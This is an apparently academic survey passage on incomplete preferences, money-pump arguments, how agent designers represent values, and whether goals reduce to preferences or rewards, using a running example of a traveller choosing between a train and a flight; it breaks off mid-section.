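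A set of utility functions can do better. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), this is the dominant way of representing incomplete preferences. The agent prefers A to B if every function in the set ranks A higher, and has a gap if the functions disagree. If Ana values an hour at home at €10, the flight is better by €120 in money and time, while the train saves 210 kg of CO2. Suppose she can say only that avoiding a kilogram is worth between €0.30 and €1. The saving is then worth between €63 and €210, so some of her functions favour the flight and others the train. The gap would remain if either ticket were €5 cheaper. The flight would rank higher on every function only if it cost less than €30, and the train only if it cost less than €123.

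Preferences can have gaps for several reasons. Ana may not have thought enough about the options, in which case further reflection would reveal a ranking. Her present attitudes may not determine a ranking, so that she could settle the comparison either way. Or her values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing emissions against time with her family.

The small-improvement test shows a gap only if indifference is transitive, which is a weakness in cases like the coffee cups. A drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar might be indifferent between two cups, and still be indifferent after a tiny improvement to one of them. This matters less for Ana, who does notice €5. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions of rationality such arguments need in order to reveal incompleteness. They also argue that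 these cases threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete. Ana's pattern, for example, breaks transitivity if she is indifferent between the train and both flights, but not if she has gaps.

Someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one as a lawyer may have incomplete preferences. Gustafsson considers another interpretation in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that it may be indeterminate which preference the person has. The two are easy to confuse because the person would hesitate either way.

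Completeness has been doubted from the start. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" whether the assumption was appropriate, and Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence, that people do make choices in the end. But this doesn't show that their preferences are complete, because Ana can pick the train arbitrarily without thinking it as good as the flight.

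Savage instead worked with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete, because two options can't each be strictly preferred to the other. For Ana, however, it isn't transitive. The €115 flight is not preferred to the train, and the train is not preferred to the €120 flight, but the €115 flight is preferred to the €120 flight.

The way data are collected can also hide gaps in preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data used in AI alignment generally come from people who must pick one of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. A perfectly rational person who is forced to choose can then look error-prone. If Ana had to compare the train and the flight ten times and chose each five times, the model above would give them equal utility and wrongly predict that a small discount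 on one would make her prefer it.

An agent can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Ana's preferences are incomplete because she has compared the train and the flight and still has no ranking of them.

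### The money-pump argument for completeness

Some AI safety researchers have argued that any sufficiently advanced agent will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. If so, advanced agents would have no gaps in their preferences. Thornley replies that the theorems usually cited for this claim don't support it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't show that agents who violate its axioms can be exploited. The claim has to rest on money-pump arguments, which depend on further assumptions.

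Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump for gaps. Suppose Ana holds a ticket for the €120 flight, and a dealer offers to swap it for the €180 train if she pays the €60 difference. She doesn't prefer the flight, so she might accept. The dealer then offers to swap the train for the original flight and refund €55, which would bring her total cost to €125. She doesn't prefer the train to the flight at that price either, so she might accept again. She would then have her original ticket but have paid €5 more for it.

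Ana doesn't have to make both swaps, since at each step she could just as reasonably refuse. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. This policy guarantees that Ana won't lose. Once she has given up the €120 flight for the train, she must refuse the €125 flight. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the €125 flight to the train. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices.

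Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump doesn't force Ana to lose money, but he has one that he thinks does. Ana again starts with the €120 flight and knows that she will receive up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series:

1. Keep the flight, but pay €5 more (€125 in total).
2. Keep the flight, but pay €10 more (€130 in total).
3. Swap to the train for €180 in total.
4. Swap to the train for €185 in total.

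If Ana declines all four offers, she keeps the flight at €120. The argument works backwards from the last offer, where she has a gap between the €185 train and the €120 flight and so might choose either. If she declines the third offer, she may therefore end up paying €185 for a train she could have had for €180, and she has no chance of getting anything she prefers to the €180 train. Under Gustafsson's precaution principle, she should not take such a risk, so she would accept the third offer.

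At the second offer, then, she is really choosing between the €130 flight and the €180 train. She has a gap here too, so she might choose either. If she declines the first offer, she therefore risks ending up with the flight at €130 when she could have had it for €125, again with no chance of anything she prefers. By the same principle, she accepts the first offer and pays €5 for a ticket she already had.

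The obvious reply is that Ana controls her own later choices. She can decide at the start to decline everything. Under Thornley's policy, she will then refuse the €130 flight if she has turned down the €125 one, and the €185 train if she has turned down the €180 one. This removes the risks that Gustafsson's argument depends on.

Gustafsson rejects this because he holds that only the options still open should affect a choice. When the fourth offer arrives, the €180 train is gone, and he regards Ana's refusal of it as a sunk cost. The dispute over completeness therefore depends largely on whether an agent may let its earlier choices guide later ones. Bratman's account of intention suggests that it may, since a settled plan is useful because it keeps us from deciding afresh at every moment. Gustafsson argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to plans face problems of their own.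 But even if he is right about rationality, Thornley is disputing a prediction about advanced AI, and a designer could build an agent that remembers what it has refused.

Sami Petersen develops this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He distinguishes agents that nobody can force into a sure loss from agents that meet the stronger condition of never accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. His rule has the agent choose among whole plans rather than single steps. It is related to strong maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be incomplete.

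A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because an agent fills the gaps in her preferences as soon as she chooses a plan. This is partly right, since once Ana has swapped to the train, she refuses the €125 flight just as someone who preferred the train would. But she differs from such a person when she faces a new decision. Someone indifferent between the train and a €115 flight would have to prefer the train to a €120 flight and would always choose it, whereas Ana might choose either.

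Gaps also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss has put a train ticket in one of two envelopes and a flight ticket in the other, and someone adds €5 to the left envelope. The left envelope offers the same even chance of train or flight as the right, plus €5, so it seems clearly better. Yet whichever way the coin fell, Ana doesn't prefer what is in the left envelope to what is in the right, because an extra €5 isn't enough to make her prefer either ticket to the other.

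In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that Ana should prefer the left envelope, because it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The rival principle permits either, because whichever envelope she takes, she won't get something she likes less than what is in the other. Ryan Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with gaps in their preferences will violate transitivity under any plausible theory that forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse. He thinks violating transitivity exposes them to more serious exploitation than the gaps themselves do. So allowing gaps creates a problem for the rules for choosing between gambles, but it doesn't show that Ana must be able to rank the train and the flight.

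### Preferences with everything else held equal

The rankings so far have been total, covering everything Ana cares about in an outcome. In conversation, people usually state narrower preferences. Someone who says "I prefer evening departures" normally means ceteris paribus (all else being equal), and might still take an afternoon train to avoid an expensive evening flight. Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle used ceteris paribus preferences to define goals.

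A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes each outcome by a few attributes and builds a partial ranking of outcomes from ceteris paribus statements, which are preferences that hold when all else is equal. The preferred value of one attribute may depend on the value of another. Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, use CP-nets to help software fill in the details of a vague goal, such as which meal to order at a restaurant.

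Suppose that both the train and the flight could leave at 14:00 or at 20:00 on Sunday. If both leave at 14:00, Ana loses the same time at home, so only €60 and 210 kg of CO2 separate them, and she prefers the train. If both leave at 20:00, the train, which takes 18 hours, arrives at 14:00 on Monday and misses the start of the conference, so she prefers the flight. She also prefers a €5 discount to the full fare. Her assistant can record this in three statements:

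| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Departure at 14:00 | Train over flight |
| Transport | Departure at 20:00 | Flight over train |
| Fare | None | €5 discount over full fare |

The assistant can now compare outcomes that differ in one attribute and link the comparisons into chains. The discounted 14:00 train beats the full-fare 14:00 train, which beats the full-fare 14:00 flight, so the discounted train beats the full-fare flight. But no chain connects the 14:00 train with the 20:00 flight, even if the flight is discounted, because no statement compares departure times. The network reproduces the pattern of the small-improvement test, with two best outcomes and no ranking between them.

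Ana may have a ranking that she never mentioned, so this silence doesn't prove that she has a gap. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues explain that when neither outcome ranks above the other, the statements contain too little information to show that either is preferred. Their agents therefore often use a weaker test, which an option passes if the statements don't prove that it is worse. Both the 14:00 train and the 20:00 flight pass if the fares are equally discounted, so the assistant could book either or ask her.

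Suppose she answers that she prefers leaving at 20:00, everything else being equal. The assistant adds this statement and gets a complete ranking at any given fare:

20:00 flight ≻ 20:00 train ≻ 14:00 train ≻ 14:00 flight

The flight now ranks first, but the 20:00 train ranks above the 14:00 train, although the later train would make Ana miss the start of the conference. She was thinking of time at home and assumed she would arrive on time. The assistant can't fix this by making her preferred departure time depend on the transport, because her preferred transport already depends on the departure time, and the networks that Mohajeriparizi and colleagues use don't allow circular dependencies.

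Adding arrival time as an attribute would help. CP-theories, an extension of CP-nets, also allow statements that hold "regardless of" other attributes. Ana could then say that she prefers arriving by 09:00 to arriving later, regardless of departure time, transport and fare. This would rank every on-time journey above every late one, including the 14:00 train above the 20:00 train.

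## Values: standards by which options are judged

Ana's preferences rank particular journeys and fares, while her values apply to much else in her life. Thrift gives her a reason to take the cheaper flight, but also to mend a coat rather than buy a new one, and it will still do so long after the conference. Psychologists and anthropologists have proposed many definitions of value, and designers of software agents have borrowed from them freely. Some of these definitions explain values in terms of preferences or goals.

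### Three borrowed definitions

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) collects ten definitions of value before building its own formal model. One of them, by the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, defines a value as a conception of the desirable that influences which means and ends a person or group selects. The conception may be implicit, so Ana can value thrift without ever saying so. "Desirable" here means worth wanting, not merely wanted.

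The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that a way of behaving or a state of existence is preferable to its opposite. Preference is therefore part of the definition, since to value honesty is to believe that honest conduct is preferable to dishonest conduct. But the belief only compares a standard with its opposite, so Ana can think thrift preferable to extravagance without knowing whether saving €60 is worth 210 kg of CO2. Believing that something is preferable is also not the same as preferring it, since a person can believe that going to bed on time is preferable and still prefer to stay up. Because the belief must endure, a passing wish for a window seat is not a value.

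Agent researchers often use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values partly in terms of goals. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, including that they refer to desirable goals, apply across particular actions and situations, and serve as standards. The European Social Survey (2023), which uses the same account, gives social equality, fairness and helpfulness as examples of desirable goals. It also notes that honesty can be relevant at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. By contrast, Schwartz says that a norm or an attitude usually concerns something more specific.

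Helpfulness is not a goal in the narrower sense of a condition to be met. Ana can finish helping a neighbour move house on Saturday, but she won't then have finished being helpful. The psychologist Kurt Lewin made this point about fairness, which he thought guides what people do but isn't something they try to reach. If a programmer stored thrift as an achievement goal, an agent that drops each goal once it has achieved it, as GOAL agents do, would drop thrift after buying one cheap ticket. Schwartz may only mean "goal" loosely, and whether values are a special kind of goal is a question for the arguments about reduction.

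Because there are so many definitions, researchers often mean different things by "value". *Position* (2024), a survey of work on aligning AI with people, found that the values in earlier studies were often ambiguous and inconsistent. It adopted Schwartz's theory but added a category for what people want from AI tools, including usability. Usability is a standard for judging tools, though few people would list it among the principles they live by. Osman and d'Inverno take no side on whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction. They keep the idea, shared by most of the ten definitions, that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable. This is close to treating a value as a general standard for judging options, but it leaves open how an agent uses that standard to choose.

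### Valuing and wanting

People sometimes want what they judge to be worthless. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player doesn't give his opponent's injury even a small value that the fear of prison outweighs, because the injury doesn't count in favour of the blow at all. Such cases are probably rare. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it more strongly than they value it. For example, someone may value both sleep and television, think sleep is more important tonight, and still watch another episode.

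Watson separates the two kinds of case by asking whether the person loses anything by abstaining. One man thinks sex is worth something but decides that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life. Another believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The first man gives up something he values, but the second thinks he loses nothing.

Watson accepts that a desire can give a person some reason to satisfy it, because an unsatisfied desire is unpleasant. But he calls this a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that just as well. When Ana values an evening with her family, a pill that stopped her missing them would not be a substitute for it.

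The difference between valuing and wanting lies in the source of a want, not in its object. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys eating, and a record of her meals won't show which. Guilt isn't a reliable sign of a value either. A person brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. Watson would attribute that aversion to the person's upbringing, not to their values.

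On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads her to judge what to do all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if a supposed value never inclined her to do anything, we would doubt that she held it. But what moves her to act can differ from what she judges best, and Watson thinks that she is less than fully free when it does.

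Values are hard to observe. Watson concedes that he can't easily distinguish valuing from wanting by behaviour, since valuing something partly consists in wanting it. If Ana buys chocolate at every station and thinks it a waste of money each time, software that looks only at her receipts will infer that she likes chocolate, or that thrift matters little to her. Asking her is better, but Watson notes that a strong desire can temporarily influence what someone says is worthwhile, so her answer may change once she has left the shop.

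It is also unclear why calm judgements should have more authority than strong desires. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire by wanting it to move her to act. Watson objects that this second want is itself just a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. He argues instead that a person can question some of her values only from the standpoint of other values, so if she disowned them all, she would have no point of view from which to judge. This explains why she needs some values, but not why any particular value should override a strong and persistent desire. Someone who has ignored such a desire for years may eventually decide that her values were mistaken.

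### Promoting a value and honouring it

Two people can hold the same value and still disagree about how to act on it. Suppose two of Ana's colleagues are each about to lie on an expenses claim. She could stop both by telling them, falsely, that the auditor already has copies of their receipts. If she aims to promote honesty, that is, to bring about as much of it as possible, she should tell one lie to prevent two. If she aims to honour it, she should be honest herself, even though more lies will then be told.

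Consequentialists judge what is right by what promotes value. Utilitarianism counts only happiness as good, and Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* presents consequentialism as a generalisation of it which allows that other things may be good too. Critics of consequentialism think that agents should honour at least some values, even in unlucky circumstances where doing so makes the value less widespread.

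Agent researchers generally use "promotion" more narrowly, for a change from one state to another that serves a value, and call the opposite "demotion". Changing Ana's booking from the flight to the train promotes environmental care and demotes thrift and family time. Counting only such changes is natural for environmental care, since a kilogram of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it. Honesty is harder to treat this way, because many people think their own lies concern them in a way that other people's do not.

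A designer can partly achieve honouring by scoring the agent's actions as well as their results, for example by giving any plan in which the assistant lies a score of 0 for honesty. But if the assistant adds this score to its scores for other values, a large enough saving will still outweigh the lie. To ban lying strictly, the designer has to remove dishonest plans from the list before any scores are added, much as Ana's goal removes video.

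### How designers represent values

Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (2025), looked at how researchers put values into software that reasons explicitly about what to do. Their searches produced 399 results, which they narrowed to 57 papers. Among the papers that define values, the most common definition is "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Morgan and Wyner say the term often appears without an explicit definition, but they don't give a count. Some authors take its meaning for granted. Others present an abstract framework in which "value" is a placeholder for whatever a later user puts in. Leaving the term undefined is less of a fault in these frameworks, because a proof about how to combine ranked standards can hold whatever the standards are.

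The review sorts the papers by how they represent values, with three papers falling under two headings:

| Representation | Papers | What the agent has | In Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 4 | Rules that serve a value without mentioning it | "Book trains for journeys under 20 hours" |
| State or object | 36 | A label for each value, often with a record of what promotes or demotes it | "The train promotes environmental care" |
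| Function | 12 | A rule that turns a state or action into a number | "The train scores 0.84 for environmental care" |
| Numerical | 4 | A number for the value itself | "Environmental care has a weight of 0.5" |

One of the implicit systems allocates school places. Its designers want to make education more equal, but the program contains only conditions such as whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability. It can promote equality very well while those conditions suit the circumstances. If circumstances change and the conditions no longer promote equality, the program has no representation of equality to check them against. An agent with a label for equality can at least attach a new rule to it, although the agent can't work out from the label alone which school is fairer.

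Several papers use Schwartz's theory, which has ten types of value, including security, achievement, benevolence and power, but many of them use only a few. Morgan and Wyner see this as a drawback, because the theory is largely about how the types relate. Benevolence tends to conflict with power, while conformity and security can be compatible. An agent whose values include benevolence but not power can't represent that conflict.

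The reviewers also found it unclear how values relate to preferences. They consider someone who prefers apples to oranges. Saying that this person values having apples more than having oranges adds nothing to the preference, because "having apples" is a kind of outcome. The reason for the preference may be taste, which is a better candidate for a value because it also applies to bread and coffee.

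### Grounding functions and value systems

A value such as thrift can't rank two tickets until a grounding function connects it to their prices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) pair grounding functions with a value system, which combines the values by how much each matters to a particular agent. The researchers want software to learn the grounding functions and the value system from people's comparisons and choices, but a designer can also write them by hand.

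For Ana's trip, we can use these grounding functions:

- Environmental care: 1 − (kilograms of CO2 ÷ 250)
- Thrift: 1 − (price in euros ÷ 200)
- Family time: hours at home between 12:00 and 22:00 on Sunday ÷ 10

The train leaves at 14:00, so Ana gets two of the ten hours at home and the train scores 0.20 for family time. The flight gives her eight hours. To combine the scores, the assistant multiplies each by the weight of its value and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for environmental care, 0.2 for thrift and 0.3 for family time, the train gets 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.50. The last column uses weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead.

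| Option | Environmental care | Thrift | Family time | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night train | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flight | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Video | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The train ranks above the flight under the first set of weights and below it under the second, although the journeys and the meaning of the three values are the same. Video ranks first in both cases, as it would under any choice of weights.

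Formally, an alignment function, written A<sub>v</sub>, scores options for one value, and the grounding function is the list of all the alignment functions. Strictly, a value system is the ranking of options produced by combining these scores, for example with weights. Many researchers instead use "value system" for the weights or for an ordering of the values themselves, and we follow that usage here.

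A weighted sum lets a large gain on one value make up for a loss on a more important one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with two car routes. The short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, even though it is worse on the value she cares about more. If she ranked her values strictly and looked at sustainability only to break ties, she would drive through the city.

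The weights say little about importance without the grounding functions. If the assistant measured emissions against 1,000 kg instead of 250, the train would score 0.96 for environmental care and the flight 0.75. Under the first set of weights, the flight would now win by about 0.70 to 0.56, although Ana had told the assistant nothing new. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units in this way.

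Asking what trade-offs the weights imply is safer. Under the first set, a kilogram of CO2 counts for 0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.002 and a euro for 0.2 ÷ 200 = 0.001, so avoiding a kilogram is worth €2. An hour at home is worth €30. Under the second set, avoiding a kilogram is worth about 53 cents and an hour at home about €33. The weight on family time has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, but the euro value of an hour has hardly changed because the weight on thrift has risen too. The flight comes out ahead mainly because avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is now worth less. Ana may find it easier to say whether €2 a kilogram sounds right than whether environmental care deserves a weight of 0.5.

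Weights can also change with the situation. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes an agent that gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and reverses the weights in normal times. The paper defines values as general and fairly stable motivations, and the agent does hold the same two values in both situations. But if the weights could change for any reason, they would explain little about its choices.

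### Where the formalism is too tidy

A value system, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define it, ranks every option against every other, with ties allowed, so it can't represent preferential gaps. If Ana finds both sets of weights reasonable and can't choose between them, a designer could represent the gap by keeping both sets, just as a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences.

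Some values may not be suited to weighting. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object to representing a person's well-being as a single utility function, because doing so assumes that every aspect of a life fits on one scale and that trading any aspect for any other is not wrong in itself. In their model, people have a claim to function above a threshold in each of several distinct areas of life, and can set their own priorities beyond that. If Ana used a wheelchair, no discount would make up for a train without a toilet she could use. A weighted sum could get the same answer only with an enormous weight or penalty, which would hide the reason for it. Fares and hours at home can more plausibly be traded off, so an assistant may need both thresholds and weights.

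Grounding functions can also fail to capture the value they stand for. The rule for family time measures hours at home, so the flight still scores 0.80 if Ana's family are away until Monday and she spends those eight hours alone. If the rule instead measured whether the family eat together at 18:00, and they were home, the flight would score 1 and the train 0. Someone who shares Ana's weights could therefore disagree with her about the trip because they understand family time differently.

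Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people differ little in what they take a value to mean, so everyone in a setting can share one set of grounding functions and differ only in their value systems. This assumption makes people's value systems comparable, and it is reasonable where a profession has agreed on what its values mean, as doctors have for some of theirs. Elsewhere, software built on it may misclassify a disagreement about what a value means as a difference in how much people care about it.

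### Value taxonomies

Disagreements about meaning are easier to handle if the agent can store several meanings of the same value. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) develops value taxonomies for this purpose. Its main example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A group of single mothers who discussed the app wanted fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. A group supporting older people took fairness to mean sharing the work evenly among the volunteers, since the older members mostly need help and can't be expected to volunteer.

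A value taxonomy puts "fairness" at the top, the more specific concepts "balanced give and take" and "balanced workload" below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Balanced give and take can be checked in more than one way, because the app could compare a member's requests with how often she offered to help or with how often someone accepted her offer. A member whose offers others always decline would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

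The taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links run one way, from general concepts to specific ones, and never form a loop. A concept can have more than one parent, so "equal treatment" can fall under both social justice and equality. Only the checkable properties, which have nothing below them, ground a value. They can apply to actions as well as outcomes, so a taxonomy can include a rule that lying is never acceptable. Like a goal, a property can be met or not met, but it involves no commitment.

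Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine could manage with the properties alone. They keep the higher levels mainly for people, who need them when a new group has to work out what fairness should mean for it. If the older people's group had only the first group's property, they would have a rule that didn't suit them and no indication of its purpose.

Each concept can also have a number for its importance, from −1 for opposition to 1 for strong support. To keep the numbers coherent, a concept's importance must be calculated from the importance of the concepts directly below it. Osman and d'Inverno require that the order of the lower concepts not affect the result, that the higher concept get the same number as the lower ones when those are all equal, and that raising a lower number never reduce the higher one. These conditions keep the result between the lowest and highest numbers below,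 and they use a simple average.

Averaging has the odd consequence that describing a value in more detail can lower its importance. Suppose Ana gives "eating together" an importance of 0.8 and "being at home" 0.4, which makes family time 0.6. If her assistant then adds "phoning from the hotel", which she rates at 0, family time falls to 0.4, even though she cares about her family as much as before. Taking the highest number would satisfy all three conditions and leave family time at 0.8 in both cases, but it would ignore every concept except the most important one.

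## Whether goals can be reduced to preferences, or preferences to goals

Ana has the goal of being in the city by 09:00 on Monday, and she would also rather arrive on time than late. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) worked out a way to treat these as one fact described in two ways. They took preferences as fundamental and treated goals as a useful approximation to them, because goals alone can't determine which of two successful plans to choose, or what to do when no plan would succeed.

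### Goals as preferences with all else equal

The simplest proposal is that an agent has a goal if it prefers every outcome that meets the goal to every outcome that doesn't. Wellman and Doyle reject this with the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get bananas but slip on a peel along the way, or get none but win the state lottery ten years later. It could sensibly prefer the lottery win and still have bananas as its goal.

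Their own definition compares like with like. We first divide each outcome into attributes, which Wellman and Doyle call a framing. One attribute records whether a proposition γ is true, and the rest, written r, record everything else. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, r) ≽ (¬γ, r)

for every r that can occur both with γ and without it. If the preference is strict for at least one r, then γ is a strict goal.

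Ana's goal passes this test. The punctual train and the late train have the same price, emissions and hours at home, so they differ only in whether she arrives by 09:00. She prefers the punctual one, which makes arriving on time a strict goal. But no other two of her four outcomes match in this way, so the definition doesn't constrain how she ranks the journeys against video. She could rank video above both and still count as having the goal of being in the city. An assistant that followed such a ranking would leave her at home. The definition explains what is good about arriving on time, but not why her goal rules out video.

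### The raincoat example

What counts as a goal also depends on how we divide outcomes into attributes. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who cares about three things: whether she is wearing a raincoat, whether she is out in the rain, and whether her dog has fleas. She always prefers a dog without fleas. If we leave the dog aside, her preferences fix this order:

no coat, no rain ≻ coat, no rain ≻ coat, rain ≻ no coat, rain

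Suppose we treat whether an agent is in the rain, whether she is wearing a raincoat, and whether her dog has fleas as separate attributes. Staying out of the rain is then a goal, and so is having a dog without fleas. Neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is a goal, because she prefers to wear it in the rain and to go without it otherwise.

We can now replace the attribute "out in the rain" with two others, "wearing a coat and out of the rain" and "without a coat and out of the rain". These still distinguish all the outcomes. But if she is out of the rain and puts on a coat, both new attributes change as well, so all else is no longer equal. We can compare only the rainy outcomes, where she prefers the coat, so wearing a raincoat has become a goal. If the two new attributes had described being in the rain instead, going without a raincoat would have become a goal, even though her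 ranking of the outcomes is the same in each case.

Wellman and Doyle prove that this problem is general. If neither a proposition nor its opposite is a strict goal under some framing, then either the agent doesn't care about it under any framing, or one framing makes the proposition a strict goal and another makes its opposite one. Some goals, such as staying out of the rain, are more robust. If every combination of a framing's attribute values is a possible outcome, a goal under that framing is a goal under all the others.

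We can repair the raincoat case by building the condition into the goal ("if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"), considering only rainy outcomes, or looking for a more basic attribute, such as being dry. Being dry seems the best choice, because it explains why she wants the coat. But we can't infer that choice from her ranking. Someone has to decide which attributes matter, so her preferences alone don't determine her goals.

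### What goals leave out of a ranking

We can also start from an agent's goals and work out what they imply about its preferences. In Wellman and Doyle's account, one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal that the other meets and the two agree on everything the goals don't cover. This gives only a partial ordering of outcomes. Suppose again that Ana wants both to arrive on time and to eat with her family on Sunday evening. The train achieves only the first and video only the second, so her goals would not rank them even if they cost the same. The flight achieves both, but it costs more than video and emits more than either alternative, so her goals don't rank it against either one.

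These gaps are in the list of goals, and Ana may well have a complete ranking that the list doesn't capture. Wellman and Doyle prove that when all combinations of attributes are possible, the goals imply no further comparisons. To get a unique choice, a designer has to specify how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another and how the goals interact.

Interactions also explain why a goal of achieving "p and q" need not make p a goal. Suppose Ana wants to be registered for a conference and to be in the city where it is held. If she can't have both, she would rather have neither, because the registration fee is wasted if she stays at home and the fare is wasted if she can't get in. She prefers having both to each of the other three outcomes, so the combination is a goal under any framing. Being registered is not a goal on its own, because she prefers to be unregistered if she isn't going.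 Planning programs often split a combined goal into parts and pursue each separately. An assistant that did so might pay the fee, find that every train and flight was full, and leave Ana worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Whether further preferences can supply commitment

In most planning systems, a goal marks a state as desirable, and adopting it commits the agent to pursuing that state. Wellman and Doyle concede that their account covers only desirability, and they refer to Cohen and Levesque for an analysis of intention. The obvious way to extend their reduction to cover commitment is to add a preference that makes the agent stick to its plans.

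One preference that might explain a goal's persistence is a preference for avoiding the effort of replanning. Suppose Ana has chosen one of two identical 20:00 flights and would pay €2 to avoid the effort of switching. She now prefers her chosen flight and will keep it unless the other becomes more than €2 cheaper. This probably explains much ordinary persistence. But she weighs this effort against other considerations, so a €5 discount on the other flight outweighs it, whereas a persistent goal of taking the original flight would survive the discount unless the goal depended on the prices being equal. We could raise the €2 to €1,000, but Ana would then still travel after the organisers had cancelled the conference. To describe her behaviour correctly, we would have to set the amount to zero in exactly the cases where an agent may give up a commitment.

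A preference for consistency has a similar weakness. Ana might prefer outcomes in which she does what she decided to do. A utility function can represent this if the description of each outcome includes her earlier decisions. But defining commitment as this preference is circular, because the preference already refers to what she has decided. It also gives her no reason to choose one flight over the other while she is still deciding, since both are equally consistent with her earlier decisions. She may also prefer having some plan to having none, which would give her a reason to pick a flight at random, but her preferences would still not determine which one she picked.

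Preferences are better at explaining why commitment is useful. Constant reconsideration wastes time, so a designer could use the agent's preferences and the time deliberation takes to work out how firmly it should keep its goals. Wellman and Doyle themselves note that commitment fixes some attributes of the outcome, which narrows the planner's search by leaving it fewer attributes to consider. An agent that dropped its goals would therefore lose this help with planning, even if its ranking of outcomes stayed the same.

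The wording of a goal can matter for the same reason. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Both goals favour much the same behaviour, but cooking at home may be easier to plan for, because a person can start with a single dish instead of thinking about all the restaurants to avoid. A ranking of behaviour would not distinguish these goals, though someone trying to change her habits might do better with one than the other.

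### Goals as rewards

Reinforcement learning provides another way to encode goals. In it, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the program adds up these numbers, usually giving less weight to later steps. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total reward.

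Ana's goal seems easy to encode by giving the assistant a reward of 1 if she arrives by 09:00 and 0 for every other step. Problems arise when a designer also rewards progress. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner training for a marathon rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If getting slower carries no penalty, her best policy is to repeatedly slow down and then improve. She can avoid this by also penalising herself for slowing down.

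Some tasks cannot be encoded in a Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that fix an action for every state), an ordering of policies, and an ordering of sequences of steps. For each kind, they proved that no Markov reward function works for some combinations of task and environment. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot's state includes only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

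Their argument is easier to follow with two choices. Suppose Ana wants to go one way by train and the other way by plane, in either order. The assistant gets a reward for each leg:

| Leg | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Outward | a | b |
| Return | c | d |

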